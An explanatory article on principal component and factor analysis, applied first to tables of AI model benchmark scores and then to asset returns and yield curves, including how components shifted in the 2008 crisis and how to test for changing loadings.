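# Principal components of AI model behaviour across systems and over time

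## What does principal component analysis do to a table of test scores?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums that keep most of their variation. Karl Pearson proposed it in 1901 and Harold Hotelling rediscovered it in 1933, according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026). Factor analysis, a related method, developed separately in psychology. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that students who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Louis Thurstone extended the idea to several factors in the 1930s. Biologists now apply PCA to bone measurements, meteorologists to air pressure and investors to share prices.

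More recently, researchers have tried both methods on AI models. Developers and outside testers score each model on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and models that do well on one usually do well on others, as Spearman's students did. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, dates the first factor analysis of language models to a 2023 paper by Burnell and colleagues. Researchers want to describe each model with a few numbers instead of dozens, but it is harder to work out what those numbers mean. One component can summarise today's scores very well without measuring a real ability. Even if it does measure one, that ability may not show up in the same way in the models of two years from now.

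### From scores to components

Principal component analysis starts with a score matrix of n rows, one per model, and K columns, one per benchmark. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) set out the standard calculation in *Principal component analysis*.

PCA usually begins by standardising each column, which means subtracting the column's mean from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. A value of 1.5 then means one and a half standard deviations above the average model, whatever the benchmark. PCA analyses variance, and variance depends on units, so without this step a coding benchmark on which models range from 5% to 80% would dominate a reading benchmark on which they range from 85% to 92%. However, standardising also gives a trivial benchmark the same weight in the calculation as an important one.

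Next comes the correlation matrix R, a K-by-K table that holds the correlation between every pair of columns and has 1s on its diagonal. The task is then to choose one weight per benchmark, a₁ to a_K, so that the weighted sum of the standardised columns varies as much as possible from model to model. The variance of that sum is the total of aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs of benchmarks i and j, including each benchmark paired with itself. Anyone could inflate it by multiplying all the weights by ten, so the method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Maximising the variance under that constraint leads to the equation

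Ra = λa.

A list of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of R. Multiplying it by R stretches it by λ, its eigenvalue, without changing its direction. The eigenvalue is also the variance of the weighted sum, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component. The eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue gives the sum that varies most among sums uncorrelated with the first component, and so on.

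A component's loadings are the weights in its eigenvector, and a model's component score is the sum of its standardised scores multiplied by those weights. The component's explained share is λ/K, where λ is its eigenvalue, because each of the K standardised columns has a variance of 1 and so the eigenvalues add up to K.

Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the output with 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal, each measured in nine ways. They did not need to standardise the measurements because all nine were in the same units. The first component accounted for 78.8% of the variance, and its loadings all had the same sign, so it measured overall size. The second accounted for 16.7% and contrasted the three length measurements with the six of height and width, so it described shape.

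Differences in sign and terminology can confuse readers who compare papers. A component's sign is arbitrary because flipping every weight leaves the variance unchanged, so two software packages may return the same component with opposite signs. Some authors also use "loading" for the correlation between a benchmark and the component, which *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) shows is the eigenvector entry multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. A table with fewer models than benchmarks has at most n − 1 components with any variance, where n is the number of models, so ten models tested on thirty benchmarks will never appear to vary along more than nine dimensions.

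### Five benchmarks, worked by hand

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, each row of R holds one 1 and four 0.7s. Multiplying R by a set of equal weights gives 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8 times those weights, so equal weights form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.8. Weights that sum to zero, such as +1 on one benchmark, −1 on another and 0 on the rest, also form an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. There are four independent eigenvectors of this second kind, so the five eigenvalues sum to 3.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 5, the number of benchmarks.

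The general formula for K benchmarks with a common positive correlation r, which Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021), in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*, give among their examples, is

λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r, and every other eigenvalue is 1 − r.

So the first component carries 3.8/5 = 76% of the variance. Its five weights are all 1/√5, or 0.447, and its correlation with each benchmark is 0.447 × √3.8, or 0.87. A loading of 0.45 in one paper and 0.87 in another can therefore describe the same component. The other four components are not uniquely determined. They each have a variance of 0.3, and any set of weights that sum to zero can define one, as *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) points out.

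Suppose a model's standardised scores on the five benchmarks are 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. They add up to 5, so its component score is 5 × 0.447 = 2.24. Multiplying 2.24 by each benchmark's weight, 0.447, gives a reconstructed score of 1.0 on every benchmark. The component score omits the residuals (0.2, −0.2, 0, −0.5 and 0.5), which show what this model is unusually good or bad at.

The effective dimension is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 25/(14.44 + 0.36), or about 1.7. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes such measures as the number of equal, uncorrelated dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. These measures do not separate signal from noise, and a value of 1.7 does not mean that one or two abilities underlie the scores.

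Adding benchmarks changes these figures only modestly. The first component's share is r + (1 − r)/K, which is 76% for five benchmarks and 70.6% for fifty. As the number of benchmarks grows, the share approaches the correlation r, a limit that *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (2022) proves for sample data. The effective dimension rises towards 1/r², or about 2.0, but it can mislead when there are few models or few benchmarks. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) stress in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that it is sensitive to the number of rows and columns in the table.

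Real correlations are never all equal. Stepanov and colleagues show that the formula then gives a lower bound, so the first eigenvalue is at least 1 + (K − 1)c, where c is the average correlation. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (2025) uses a similar bound for share prices, where the dominant component is the market factor.

### Why the first component looks general

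Researchers often call a first component "general" when every benchmark loads on it with the same sign. If all the correlations are positive, the loadings must share a sign, so a general component adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. A set of weights with mixed signs cannot maximise the variance, because changing every minus to a plus raises each term aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ whose two weights had opposite signs and leaves the other terms unchanged, while the squared weights still add up to 1. The full result is the Perron–Frobenius theorem, and *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), a set of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, uses it to make the same point about factor analysis.

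Algebra does not fix the first component's share of the variance, but a fairly large share is easy to get. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no common cause behind them, and fitted a single factor to each. Over a thousand runs, the factor described 47% of the variance on average. When he kept the correlations between 0 and 0.5, it still described 29%. A researcher who reports that one factor explains 45% of the variance in five tests has therefore found no more than Shalizi's first set of random tables produced on average.

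When a whole battery of tests correlates at 0.7, the pattern needs an explanation, because the tests could have been unrelated or traded off against each other. One possible explanation is a single common cause, as Spearman proposed. In 1914 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson described another, in which there are a very large number of independent abilities and each test draws on a sizeable random selection of them. Any two tests then share some abilities, so their scores correlate and a general factor appears although no single ability dominates. PCA uses only the correlations, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

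### How many components to keep

Every table yields a full set of components, and most of the small ones are noise, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. The crudest method is to keep enough to reach a fixed share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common cut-off and call it subjective. Another method is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order, which is called a scree plot, and look for the point where the curve flattens. This works when a clear gap separates structure from noise, but without one, different analysts will place that point differently.

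Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should carry at least as much variance as one original column. The rule can keep components that are only noise, because the eigenvalues average exactly 1 and scatter around that average even in a table of pure noise. For large tables of uncorrelated data, random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue at about (1 + √(K/n))², which is roughly 2.25 for K = 20 benchmarks and n = 80 models.

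Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the corresponding random ones. Kearns ran it on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and kept five factors. Del Giudice ranks parallel analysis among the best-performing methods but warns that it may keep too few factors when the underlying factors are strongly correlated.

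Parallel analysis also treats the rows as independent. Public leaderboards hold many variants of the same few base models, so a table with thousands of rows may contain far fewer independent cases. Kearns describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591, partly to remove redundant models. Parallel analysis on the full table would set the noise threshold too low.

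A stricter test is to hide some scores, fit the components to the rest, and see how many components predict the hidden scores best. The hidden cells have to be scattered over both rows and columns, as in the scheme that Vaccari (2025) used in a comparison of such rules for neural recordings. If the analyst hides whole rows instead, the component scores for those rows must be computed from the same numbers they are meant to predict, so adding components always seems to help. Scattering the hidden cells assumes that they resemble the visible ones, which is reasonable for random gaps in a table but much less so for a new generation of models.

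### Factor analysis and the error term

PCA re-describes the data. With all K components it reproduces every score exactly, quirks included. Factor analysis starts from a claim about where the scores came from:

score = loading × factor + error,

with one such product for each factor. The factor is an unobserved variable, and each benchmark has its own error term, uncorrelated with the factors and with the other errors. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the main consequence: under a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

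In the five-benchmark example, where every correlation is 0.7, every factor loading must be √0.7, or 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance. The remaining 30% is specific to that benchmark. PCA gave 76% for the same table because its first component also absorbs some of the benchmark-specific variance, which PCA does not model separately. With fifty benchmarks correlated at 0.7, the gap would shrink from six percentage points to 0.6. Kearns makes the general point that PCA, read as a factor model, sets the error to zero, so oddities of prompt wording or answer format in a single benchmark affect the estimate of ability.

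A major advantage of the factor model is that data can contradict it. A one-factor model for seven tests has to reproduce 21 correlations with seven loadings, and most tables of correlations don't fit. In particular, for any four tests i, j, k and l, the product rᵢⱼ × rₖₗ must equal rᵢₗ × rₖⱼ. Spearman found that his school grades came close to satisfying this "tetrad equation" and concluded that general intelligence exists. Larger batteries of tests later departed from it by more than sampling error could explain, which led Thurstone to propose several factors. Even if the equation had held, it would not have established that general intelligence exists, because Thomson's model of many small abilities can satisfy it too.

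The share of variance explained cannot replace such a test. Shalizi fits one factor to eight statistics on the US states in the 1970s, including income, illiteracy, murder rate and days of frost. The factor explains 40% of the variance, which would be considered adequate in many papers. Yet a formal test rejects the hypothesis that one factor is enough, with a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion.

### Rotation

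With two or more factors, there is a further ambiguity. For example, four benchmarks might consist of two mathematics tests and two language tests, where tests of the same subject correlate at 0.74 and tests of different subjects correlate at 0.24. Both of the following sets of factor loadings reproduce those correlations exactly.

| Benchmark | Set A, factor 1 | Set A, factor 2 | Set B, factor 1 | Set B, factor 2 |
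|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Geometry | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Reading | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Translation | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Share of variance | 49% | 25% | 37% | 37% |

Set A describes a general ability plus a contrast between mathematics and language, while Set B describes a mathematical ability and a linguistic one, with a little overlap. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees turns Set A into Set B. The analyst multiplies the factor scores by a rotation matrix and the loadings by its inverse. The two cancel, so the fit is identical, but the largest factor's share drops from 49% to 37%.

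Unrotated PCA resolves the ambiguity by requiring each component to carry as much of the remaining variance as possible, which selects Set A. This makes the answer unique (barring ties between eigenvalues), but it gives no reason to think that minds or models are built along those axes. Analysts rotate because solutions like Set B are easier to name. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) describes the usual practice of labelling a factor by what the variables with large loadings on it have in common. Varimax, the most popular rotation method, looks for the rotation that pushes loadings towards either large values or zero. Jolliffe and Cadima caution that rotated components can look quite different if the analyst keeps one more component.

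Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng defended varimax in 2023. In Shalizi's paraphrase, they assume that most cases stand out on only one or a few of the true factors, so the data have preferred axes. Shalizi agrees in *Factor Models in Statistics* that using those axes is reasonable if the assumption holds, but he argues that choosing others would only make the description more complicated, not wrong. With a single factor, the only choice left is its sign.

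### Item response theory

PCA and factor analysis, as described so far, take a benchmark's overall score as given. Item response theory goes down to the single question. In its three-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers correctly is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models, and c is the chance of guessing right. Take a four-option question with c = 0.25 and a = 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Two units more ability raise that to 91%, and another two units to 99%.

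Unlike a straight line, the curve reflects the fact that the same gain in ability moves a score a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all near the top. It also lets analysts place models that answered different questions on one scale, as long as enough of the questions overlap. The basic version assumes a single ability, so it cannot be evidence that there is only one. Multidimensional versions exist, but they have the rotation problem again.

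### Missing cells and scores near the limits

A correlation matrix needs a score for every model on every test, and tables of AI scores rarely have them all. Kearns found incomplete results for 181 of 4,576 models, saw no link between the gaps and model size, publication date or performance, and dropped those rows. Dropping 4% of the rows is harmless, but dropping every incomplete row from a table pieced together from many developers' announcements might leave almost nothing. One could instead compute each correlation from the models that have both scores, but the entries would then come from different sets of models, and the matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which would mean negative variances.

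The usual alternative is imputation, which fills the gaps with estimates. Filling every gap with the column average generally weakens the correlations and makes the first component look too small. A more refined method predicts each missing score from the components and refits until the estimates stop changing. The filled cells then fit the components exactly, so the share of variance explained tends to come out too high. If a third of the table is filled this way, a finding that one component explains most of the variance partly reflects the assumption that the missing scores follow the components.

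Percentage scores are hard to compare near 0 and 100 because they can't go past those limits. Once most models score above 95% on a benchmark, little variance remains in that column and much of it is luck, but standardising scales it up to match every other column. The logit transform, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, offsets the compression near the limits by stretching the ends of the scale. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% becomes larger than the step from 50% to 90%. For multiple-choice tests, Kearns also allows for guessing by replacing the fraction inside the logarithm with (p − c)/(1 − p), where c is the score expected from guessing. On his data, the transform improved the fit of a five-factor model, reducing the root-mean-square error of approximation, a standard measure of misfit, from 0.088 to 0.062.

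The transform also stretches noise. On a test of 100 questions, the one-question difference between 98 and 99 correct answers counts for about as much after the transform as the difference between 50 and 67. A perfect score has no logit, and in the corrected version neither does a score at or below the guessing rate, so the analyst has to move such scores slightly inwards or leave them out.

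## How few components drive asset returns, and what changes in a crisis?

Financial analysts have applied PCA to far longer tables than anyone has for AI models, and they have seen the components change through several crises. Their tables have one column per asset and one row per date. Each cell holds a return, the change in the asset's price since the previous date, usually in logarithms. Analysts prefer returns to prices because series that drift over time can look closely related even when they are unrelated.

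### Returns as loadings times factors

The standard model of returns, as Alouadi and Lehalle (2026), in *The Fundamental Structure of Risk*, set it out, has the same form as the factor model of test scores:

return = loading × factor + residual.

Here a factor takes one value per date, the loading measures an asset's sensitivity to the factor, and the residual is the part of the return specific to that asset. If the stock-market factor rises by 2% in a week, a share with a loading of 1.2 should gain 2.4%. If the share gains 3%, its residual is 0.6%.

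With one factor and unrelated residuals, the covariance of two assets is the product of their loadings times the factor's variance. An asset's variance is its squared loading times the factor's variance, plus the variance of its residual. Correlations therefore depend on the factor's volatility as well as the loadings, so a rise in correlations during a crisis doesn't by itself show that the loadings changed.

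Some theories specify the factors in advance. The capital asset pricing model of the 1960s has a single factor, the market as a whole. Arbitrage pricing theory, from 1976, doesn't specify how many factors there are or what they are, and PCA is one way to estimate them from returns. Alouadi and Lehalle point out the drawback that PCA factors have no economic labels.

The assumption that residuals are unrelated is too strict for most markets. Some news affects two oil companies but not a supermarket, so the oil companies' residuals are correlated. In 1983 Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild therefore proposed an approximate factor model, which allows weak correlations among the residuals. Lin and Michailidis (2019), in *Approximate Factor Models with Strongly Correlated Idiosyncratic Errors*, describe the condition that separates factors from residuals. As the number of assets grows, the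 eigenvalues of the factors must grow without limit, while those of the residuals stay bounded. A factor in this sense affects a substantial part of the market, however many assets the analyst adds. When residuals are strongly correlated, the usual methods count too many factors.

### The market, the sectors and the yield curve

The first component of share returns is usually a market component, with roughly equal weights on every share. The next few tend to pick out sectors, according to earlier studies summarised in *Temporal Evolution of Financial Market Correlations* (Fenn, Porter and colleagues, 2010). National stock markets show a similar pattern, with regions in place of sectors. *State and group dynamics of world stock market by principal component analysis* (Nobi and Lee, 2015) analysed the daily closing prices of 25 national indices from 1998 to 2012, one year at a time. The first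 component carried between 30% and 60% of the variance and the second about 10%. Plotting each index by its correlations with these two components separated European, American and Asian groups, although China and Israel fitted none of them. Daily closing prices may understate the links between regions because Tokyo closes before New York opens. Fenn and colleagues used weekly returns to reduce this problem.

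Bonds have a tighter structure. A bond's yield is the annual return to an investor who holds it to maturity, and the yield curve plots yields against maturity. Robert Litterman and José Scheinkman showed in 1991 that three factors explain most changes in the US curve, and that one of them accounts for 89.5% on average. Bliss (1997), in *Movements in the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, repeated the exercise with monthly changes in ten Treasury yields, from three months to twenty years, between 1970 and 1995. The three factors carried these shares of the variance:

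| Period | Level | Slope | Curvature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1970 – September 1979 | 74.9% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 92.2% |
| October 1979 – October 1982 | 84.0% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 95.9% |
| November 1982 – December 1995 | 83.0% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Whole period | 80.6% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

Each factor is named for the pattern of its loadings. The level factor has nearly the same loading at every maturity, so it moves the whole curve up or down. The slope factor has negative loadings on short maturities and positive ones on long maturities, so it tilts the curve. The curvature factor raises medium-term yields and lowers the longest ones, which bends the curve.

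Bliss made the same calculation for ten shares, using a moving window of 24 months. One factor never explained more than 58% of the variation in the shares, whereas since 1978 one factor had always explained at least 78% of the variation in yields. Both figures are slightly inflated, because in a window that short the first component of even ten unrelated series would explain roughly a quarter of their variance by chance. The difference is still too large to be chance, and it arises because bonds of different maturities are claims on the same government, while each company has its own business.

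A component that explains little of the variance can still matter to a particular investor. In February and March 1996, unexpectedly good economic news changed the shape of the US yield curve. The curvature factor moved by 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for level and 0.24 for slope. Bliss calculated that an investor who owned one-year and twenty-year bonds and had sold ten-year bonds short would have earned 0.27%. A hedge that assumed all yields move in parallel would have returned −0.79%, missing the portfolio's return by about one percentage point, while a hedge that matched all three factors would have returned the same 0.27%. Curvature had accounted for only 3% of the variance over the preceding years, but a hedge that left it out would have exposed this investor to its movement.

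### How smooth curves produce level, slope and curvature

*On the Factor Structure of Bond Returns* (Crump and Gospodinov, 2022) shows that regular shapes like those of these three factors arise whenever neighbouring points on a smooth curve are correlated, so the shapes may have this simpler source rather than three economic forces. The paper also shows that this correlation tends to make the number of factors look much smaller than it is.

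For example, suppose there are three maturities. Neighbouring yields have a correlation of 0.9, and the shortest and longest have a correlation of 0.81. The correlation matrix then has eigenvalues of 2.74, 0.19 and 0.07. The first component carries 91% of the variance and looks like a level factor, with weights of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.57. The second carries 6% and looks like slope, with weights of −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The third carries 2% and looks like curvature, with weights of −0.42, 0.81 and −0.42. All three patterns come from a single rule, that correlation fades with distance. If the same rule generates ten maturities, three components carry about 92% of the variance, even though the data contain ten independent shocks.

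*Shrinking the Term Structure* takes smoothness as the basic principle of bond returns and derives the slope and curvature shapes from it. It finds that four factors account for both the variation in Treasury bond returns and their averages. The three-factor description is still useful, since Bliss's hedge worked, but this makes a tidy set of loadings weaker evidence of a small number of causes. Any set of columns with a natural order, such as benchmarks arranged by difficulty, could produce similar shapes.

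### Separating signal from noise

The random-matrix threshold gives a rough test of whether a component could be an accident. In a sample of T dates, even unrelated assets have small accidental correlations, typically around 1/√T in size, and PCA exploits them. For N assets, the threshold is

(1 + √(N/T))².

Fenn and colleagues had 98 assets and used windows of 100 weeks, which puts the threshold at 3.96. A noise component could therefore carry 4% of the variance, about four times the share of an average asset. The threshold falls when there are more observations per asset. For a later study of US stocks, with 332 shares and 3,253 trading days, it is 1.74, or 0.5% of the variance.

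To check the formula, Fenn and colleagues shuffled the dates of each asset's returns separately, which kept each asset's returns the same but destroyed any relation between assets. The largest eigenvalues of the shuffled tables stayed close to 3.96, while the largest in the real data were almost ten times as high. Most components were much weaker. In an earlier study of shares, Laurent Laloux and colleagues (1999) found that 94% of the eigenvalues fell within the range expected of noise.

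The threshold works less well for the smaller components. It holds exactly only for infinitely large tables, so a noise eigenvalue can land slightly above it, and a real but weak sector factor can fall below it. It also depends on how much variance is left to explain. Once the first component carries 40% of the variance, the remainder averages 0.6 per asset, and the threshold for the other components should fall from 3.96 to about 2.4. Fenn and colleagues effectively used parallel analysis and counted six significant components in March 2001 but only three in November 2009. Part of that drop may be arithmetic, because a larger first eigenvalue leaves less variance for the others. Kaiser's rule also showed a decline over the decade, but it gave very different counts from the same data, and Fenn and colleagues concluded that neither method could determine the exact number.

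### What happened in 2008

Mark Kritzman and co-authors measure financial fragility with the absorption ratio, the share of total variance explained by a fixed number of leading components. That number is usually about a fifth of the number of assets, so for 50 industries it would be ten. A high ratio means that the industries are moving together, so a shock can spread quickly. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Predicting Financial Crises* (2010), Kritzman found that the ratio for US shares tended to rise about 40 days before major periods of turbulence between 1998 and 2009. It usually kept rising until a few days after the turbulence ended.

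Eleven years contain only a few major crises, so the evidence for a 40-day warning is thin. Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, applied the ratio to ten European banks and insurers and found no early warning. One component already explained 70% to 80% of the variation in their returns, so the ratio may have had little room to rise. The result is therefore weak evidence against using the ratio in broader markets.

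Fenn and colleagues studied the same crisis in more detail, using 98 assets that included shares, government and corporate bonds, currencies, metals, fuels and farm products. They moved a 100-week window through the data one week at a time. The first component's share of the variance jumped when the window reached the week of 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Between 19 September and 5 December it rose by ten percentage points, to nearly 40%. The next four components together lost only about three points, so most of the increase came from small losses across many minor components. Explaining 65% of the variance took twelve components in 2001 but only five by 2010.

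The make-up of the components changed as well. In 2001 and 2002 each of the first five components corresponded to one kind of asset:

- the first to bonds
- the second to shares
- the third to currencies
- the fourth to grains
- the fifth to fuels

After Lehman's collapse, nearly everything except bonds correlated strongly with the first component, while corporate bonds and many government bonds moved to the second. Fenn and colleagues measured how many assets contributed to each component with the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the component's weights. The ratio is 1 if a single asset has all the weight and 98 if all 98 assets are weighted equally. By this measure, more than 70% of the assets contributed to the first component after the collapse. The first component was a bond factor in 2001 but close to a general factor for risky assets in 2009,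 so a chart of its share of the variance over time combines measurements of two different things.

Components can also change order without any change in the underlying relationships. In the bond data, the third component usually represented Australian and New Zealand bonds and the fourth Japanese bonds. From 2002 to 2004 the two swapped places because the Japanese component had the larger variance. An analyst who compares components by number would mistake this change in ranking for a large change in loadings.

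A single extreme week stays in the window for almost two years, so the first component's measured share jumps when that week enters and remains high long after trading has calmed down. The share began rising in 2006, well before Lehman failed, so the crisis added to an existing trend. In the national stock indices studied by Nobi and Lee, the first component's share peaked in 2008 and again in 2011, during the European debt crisis.

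### A crisis can weaken the first component

The crisis made shares and commodities move together but drove European government bonds apart. When Fenn and colleagues analysed the bond indices alone, the first component explained less of the variance after Lehman's collapse than before it. Before the collapse, the government bonds of eleven European countries had an average correlation of 0.98, as if investors regarded them as nearly the same asset. Afterwards the average fell to 0.83, because investors had begun to worry that some of those governments might default.

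Pelger and Xiong (2020), in *State-Varying Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, found a related pattern in US Treasury yields alone, using daily data from July 2001 to December 2016. They let the loadings depend on the state of the economy, which they measured in several ways, including the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US share prices to be. To estimate the components at a given VIX level, they ran PCA with more weight on dates when the VIX was near that level. The method can therefore combine episodes of market stress that were years apart.

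In recessions and when the VIX was high, the level factor became less dominant and the slope factor more important. The level factor also shifted towards longer bonds, whose loadings went from below average to above average. The peak of the curvature factor moved from five-to-seven-year bonds to two-to-three-year bonds. The three factors kept their general shapes, but their composition changed enough that Pelger and Xiong advise caution with the names "level", "slope" and "curvature". The only recessions in their data are the end of the 2001 recession and the long one of 2007–2009, so the recession result may not hold for other downturns.

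These changes hardly affected the total variance explained. Three factors with constant loadings explained 99.6% of the variation in yields, and three with changing loadings explained 99.7%. Even an almost perfect fit therefore does not show that the factors have kept their meaning. Someone who only wanted to compress the data could ignore the changing loadings, but they would matter to anyone who wanted to know what a rise in the first component meant for long bonds.

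### Three changes that look alike

A first component's share can jump for at least three reasons: the factor became more volatile, the assets became more or less sensitive to it, or a new factor appeared.

Suppose ten assets each have a loading of 1 on a single factor, and the factor and each residual have a variance of 1. Every asset then has a variance of 2 and every pair a covariance of 1, so all the correlations are 0.5. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, or 55% of the total. If the factor's variance rises to 4, each asset's variance becomes 5, each covariance becomes 4 and the correlations rise to 0.8. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, or 82% of the total. The assets are more strongly correlated even though their sensitivity to the factor hasn't changed.

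Two other changes would give the first five assets the same variance of 5. Their loadings could double, or a new factor with a variance of 3 could begin to affect only them. PCA on the correlations would give these results:

| Change | First share | Second share | Weight, assets 1–5 | Weight, assets 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Factor variance rises from 1 to 4 | 82% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
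| Loadings of assets 1–5 double | 68% | 5% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| New factor affects assets 1–5 | 53% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The first share alone is a poor guide to what has changed. It rises most when the loadings have not changed, and it falls slightly when a new factor appears. In this example, the new factor shows up in the second share. Doubled loadings are harder to spot, because standardising removes most of the difference. On unstandardised returns, the weights in the third case would be 0.40 and 0.20, in the same two-to-one ratio as the loadings.

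Some changes cannot be told apart using returns alone. If all ten loadings double and the factor's variance stays at 1, the covariances are the same as if the factor's variance had risen to 4. Adding a new factor of variance 3 that affects all ten assets equally also gives the same covariances. Pelger and Xiong resolve the ambiguity by holding the factor's variance constant across states, so the loadings absorb any change. This convention is legitimate, but a reader who misses it could mistake a more volatile market for a change in how assets respond to it.

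The same problem affects a well-known real case. From October 1979 to October 1982, the US Federal Reserve focused on the money supply instead of interest rates, and yields became extremely volatile. Bliss found that the loadings on the level factor were between 0.80 and 0.85 at all maturities before, during and after this period. He concluded that yields responded to the factor as before and that the factor itself had become more volatile. However, his method sets the variance of each factor to 1 in each period he analyses, so the steady loadings show that the level factor kept its shape across maturities, but not that the size of the response stayed the same.

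A factor's share also does not always rise when the factor becomes more volatile. In the ten-asset example, if the residual variance and the factor's variance both rise to 4, the correlations return to 0.5. Something like this happened in the bond market in 1979, when all three factors became more volatile. The level factor's share rose from 75% to 84%, but it was still 83% after the volatility subsided.

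Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon made the point about volatility in their 2002 work on financial contagion, the spread of a crisis from one country to another. Economists had often treated a jump in the correlation between two markets as proof of contagion. Forbes and Rigobon showed that the correlation rises whenever the market where the crisis starts becomes more volatile, even if the link between the two is unchanged. Their correction is

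adjusted correlation = ρ / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation during the crisis and δ is the proportional increase in the first market's variance. Suppose the second market moves one for one with the first and has a residual variance of 1. If the first market's variance goes from 1 to 4, the correlation between them rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Here δ is 3, and the formula brings 0.89 back down to 0.71. When Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the US crash of 1987, the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997, almost all the apparent contagion disappeared. They called the remaining strong but stable links interdependence.

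The correction assumes that the shock starts in a known market, that the second market does not affect the first, and that no other shock hits both. These are strong assumptions for a global crisis. If they fail, the corrected figure can be too high or too low.

New factors seem to appear in some crises. *Dynamic Sparse Factor Analysis* (McAlinn, Rockova and Saha, 2018) studied a large set of US economic indicators from 2001 to 2015 with a model in which each loading can switch on or off over time. It found factors that affected certain indicators only during the crisis and later spread through other parts of the economy. A method with a fixed number of factors would have to force these temporary influences into its permanent components.

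### When a break in loadings looks like an extra factor

A change in loadings can also make the number of factors seem larger than it is. Suppose that in calm periods all ten assets have a loading of 1 on a single factor. In a crisis, five of them keep a loading of 1 and the other five, perhaps safe government bonds, switch to −1. The factor and each residual always have a variance of 1. PCA on either period alone finds one dominant component with 55% of the variance. PCA on the two periods pooled, with equal numbers of dates from each, finds two components with 30% each, even though there was only one factor at any date. One component has equal weights on all the assets, and the other contrasts the two groups.

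Pelger and Xiong show why in general terms. A single factor whose loadings differ between calm periods and crises is mathematically the same as two factors with constant loadings. One equals the original factor in calm periods and zero in crises, and the other does the reverse. Both descriptions fit the pooled data equally well. The timing suggests a single factor with changing loadings, however, because two ordinary factors would not normally alternate in this way. If all the loadings had doubled together, no extra factor would have appeared, because the pattern across assets would have been the same.

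If the loadings vary continuously, a model with constant loadings may need many more factors. In one of Pelger and Xiong's simulations, such a model needed eight factors to match a model with two factors whose loadings varied with the state. The difference was smaller in the daily returns of 332 US shares from 2004 to 2016, where a model with constant loadings needed about three more factors to explain as much variation as one whose loadings depended on the VIX. The result held on data that the models had not been fitted to, so extra flexibility alone does not explain it.

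Testing for such breaks is harder than comparing two lists of loadings, because an analyst can rotate or rescale factors without changing the fit. Two periods may have different loadings on paper but the same underlying structure. Pelger and Xiong's test asks whether one set of loadings can be turned into the other by some combination of rotation and rescaling. For a single factor with loadings λᵢ in one state and μᵢ in another, their statistic is

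(sum of λᵢμᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ² × sum of μᵢ²),

which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the ten-asset example, doubling all the loadings leaves it at 1. Doubling five of them gives 15²/(10 × 25) = 0.90, and reversing the sign of five gives 0. With several factors, the statistic has a more general form whose maximum is the number of factors.

Estimated loadings are never exactly proportional, so the test needs a threshold for how far below the maximum is too far. In Pelger and Xiong's simulations with 50 assets and 250 dates, the test missed a real but gradual change in about a third of the trials when the two states were far apart, and in 42% when they were closer. With 100 assets and 500 dates, it missed almost none. On the real data, it found different loadings at high and low VIX levels for both Treasury yields and shares. Those results come from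 many pairwise comparisons without a correction for multiple testing, so a single rejection is weak evidence, but the rejections covered wide ranges of the VIX.

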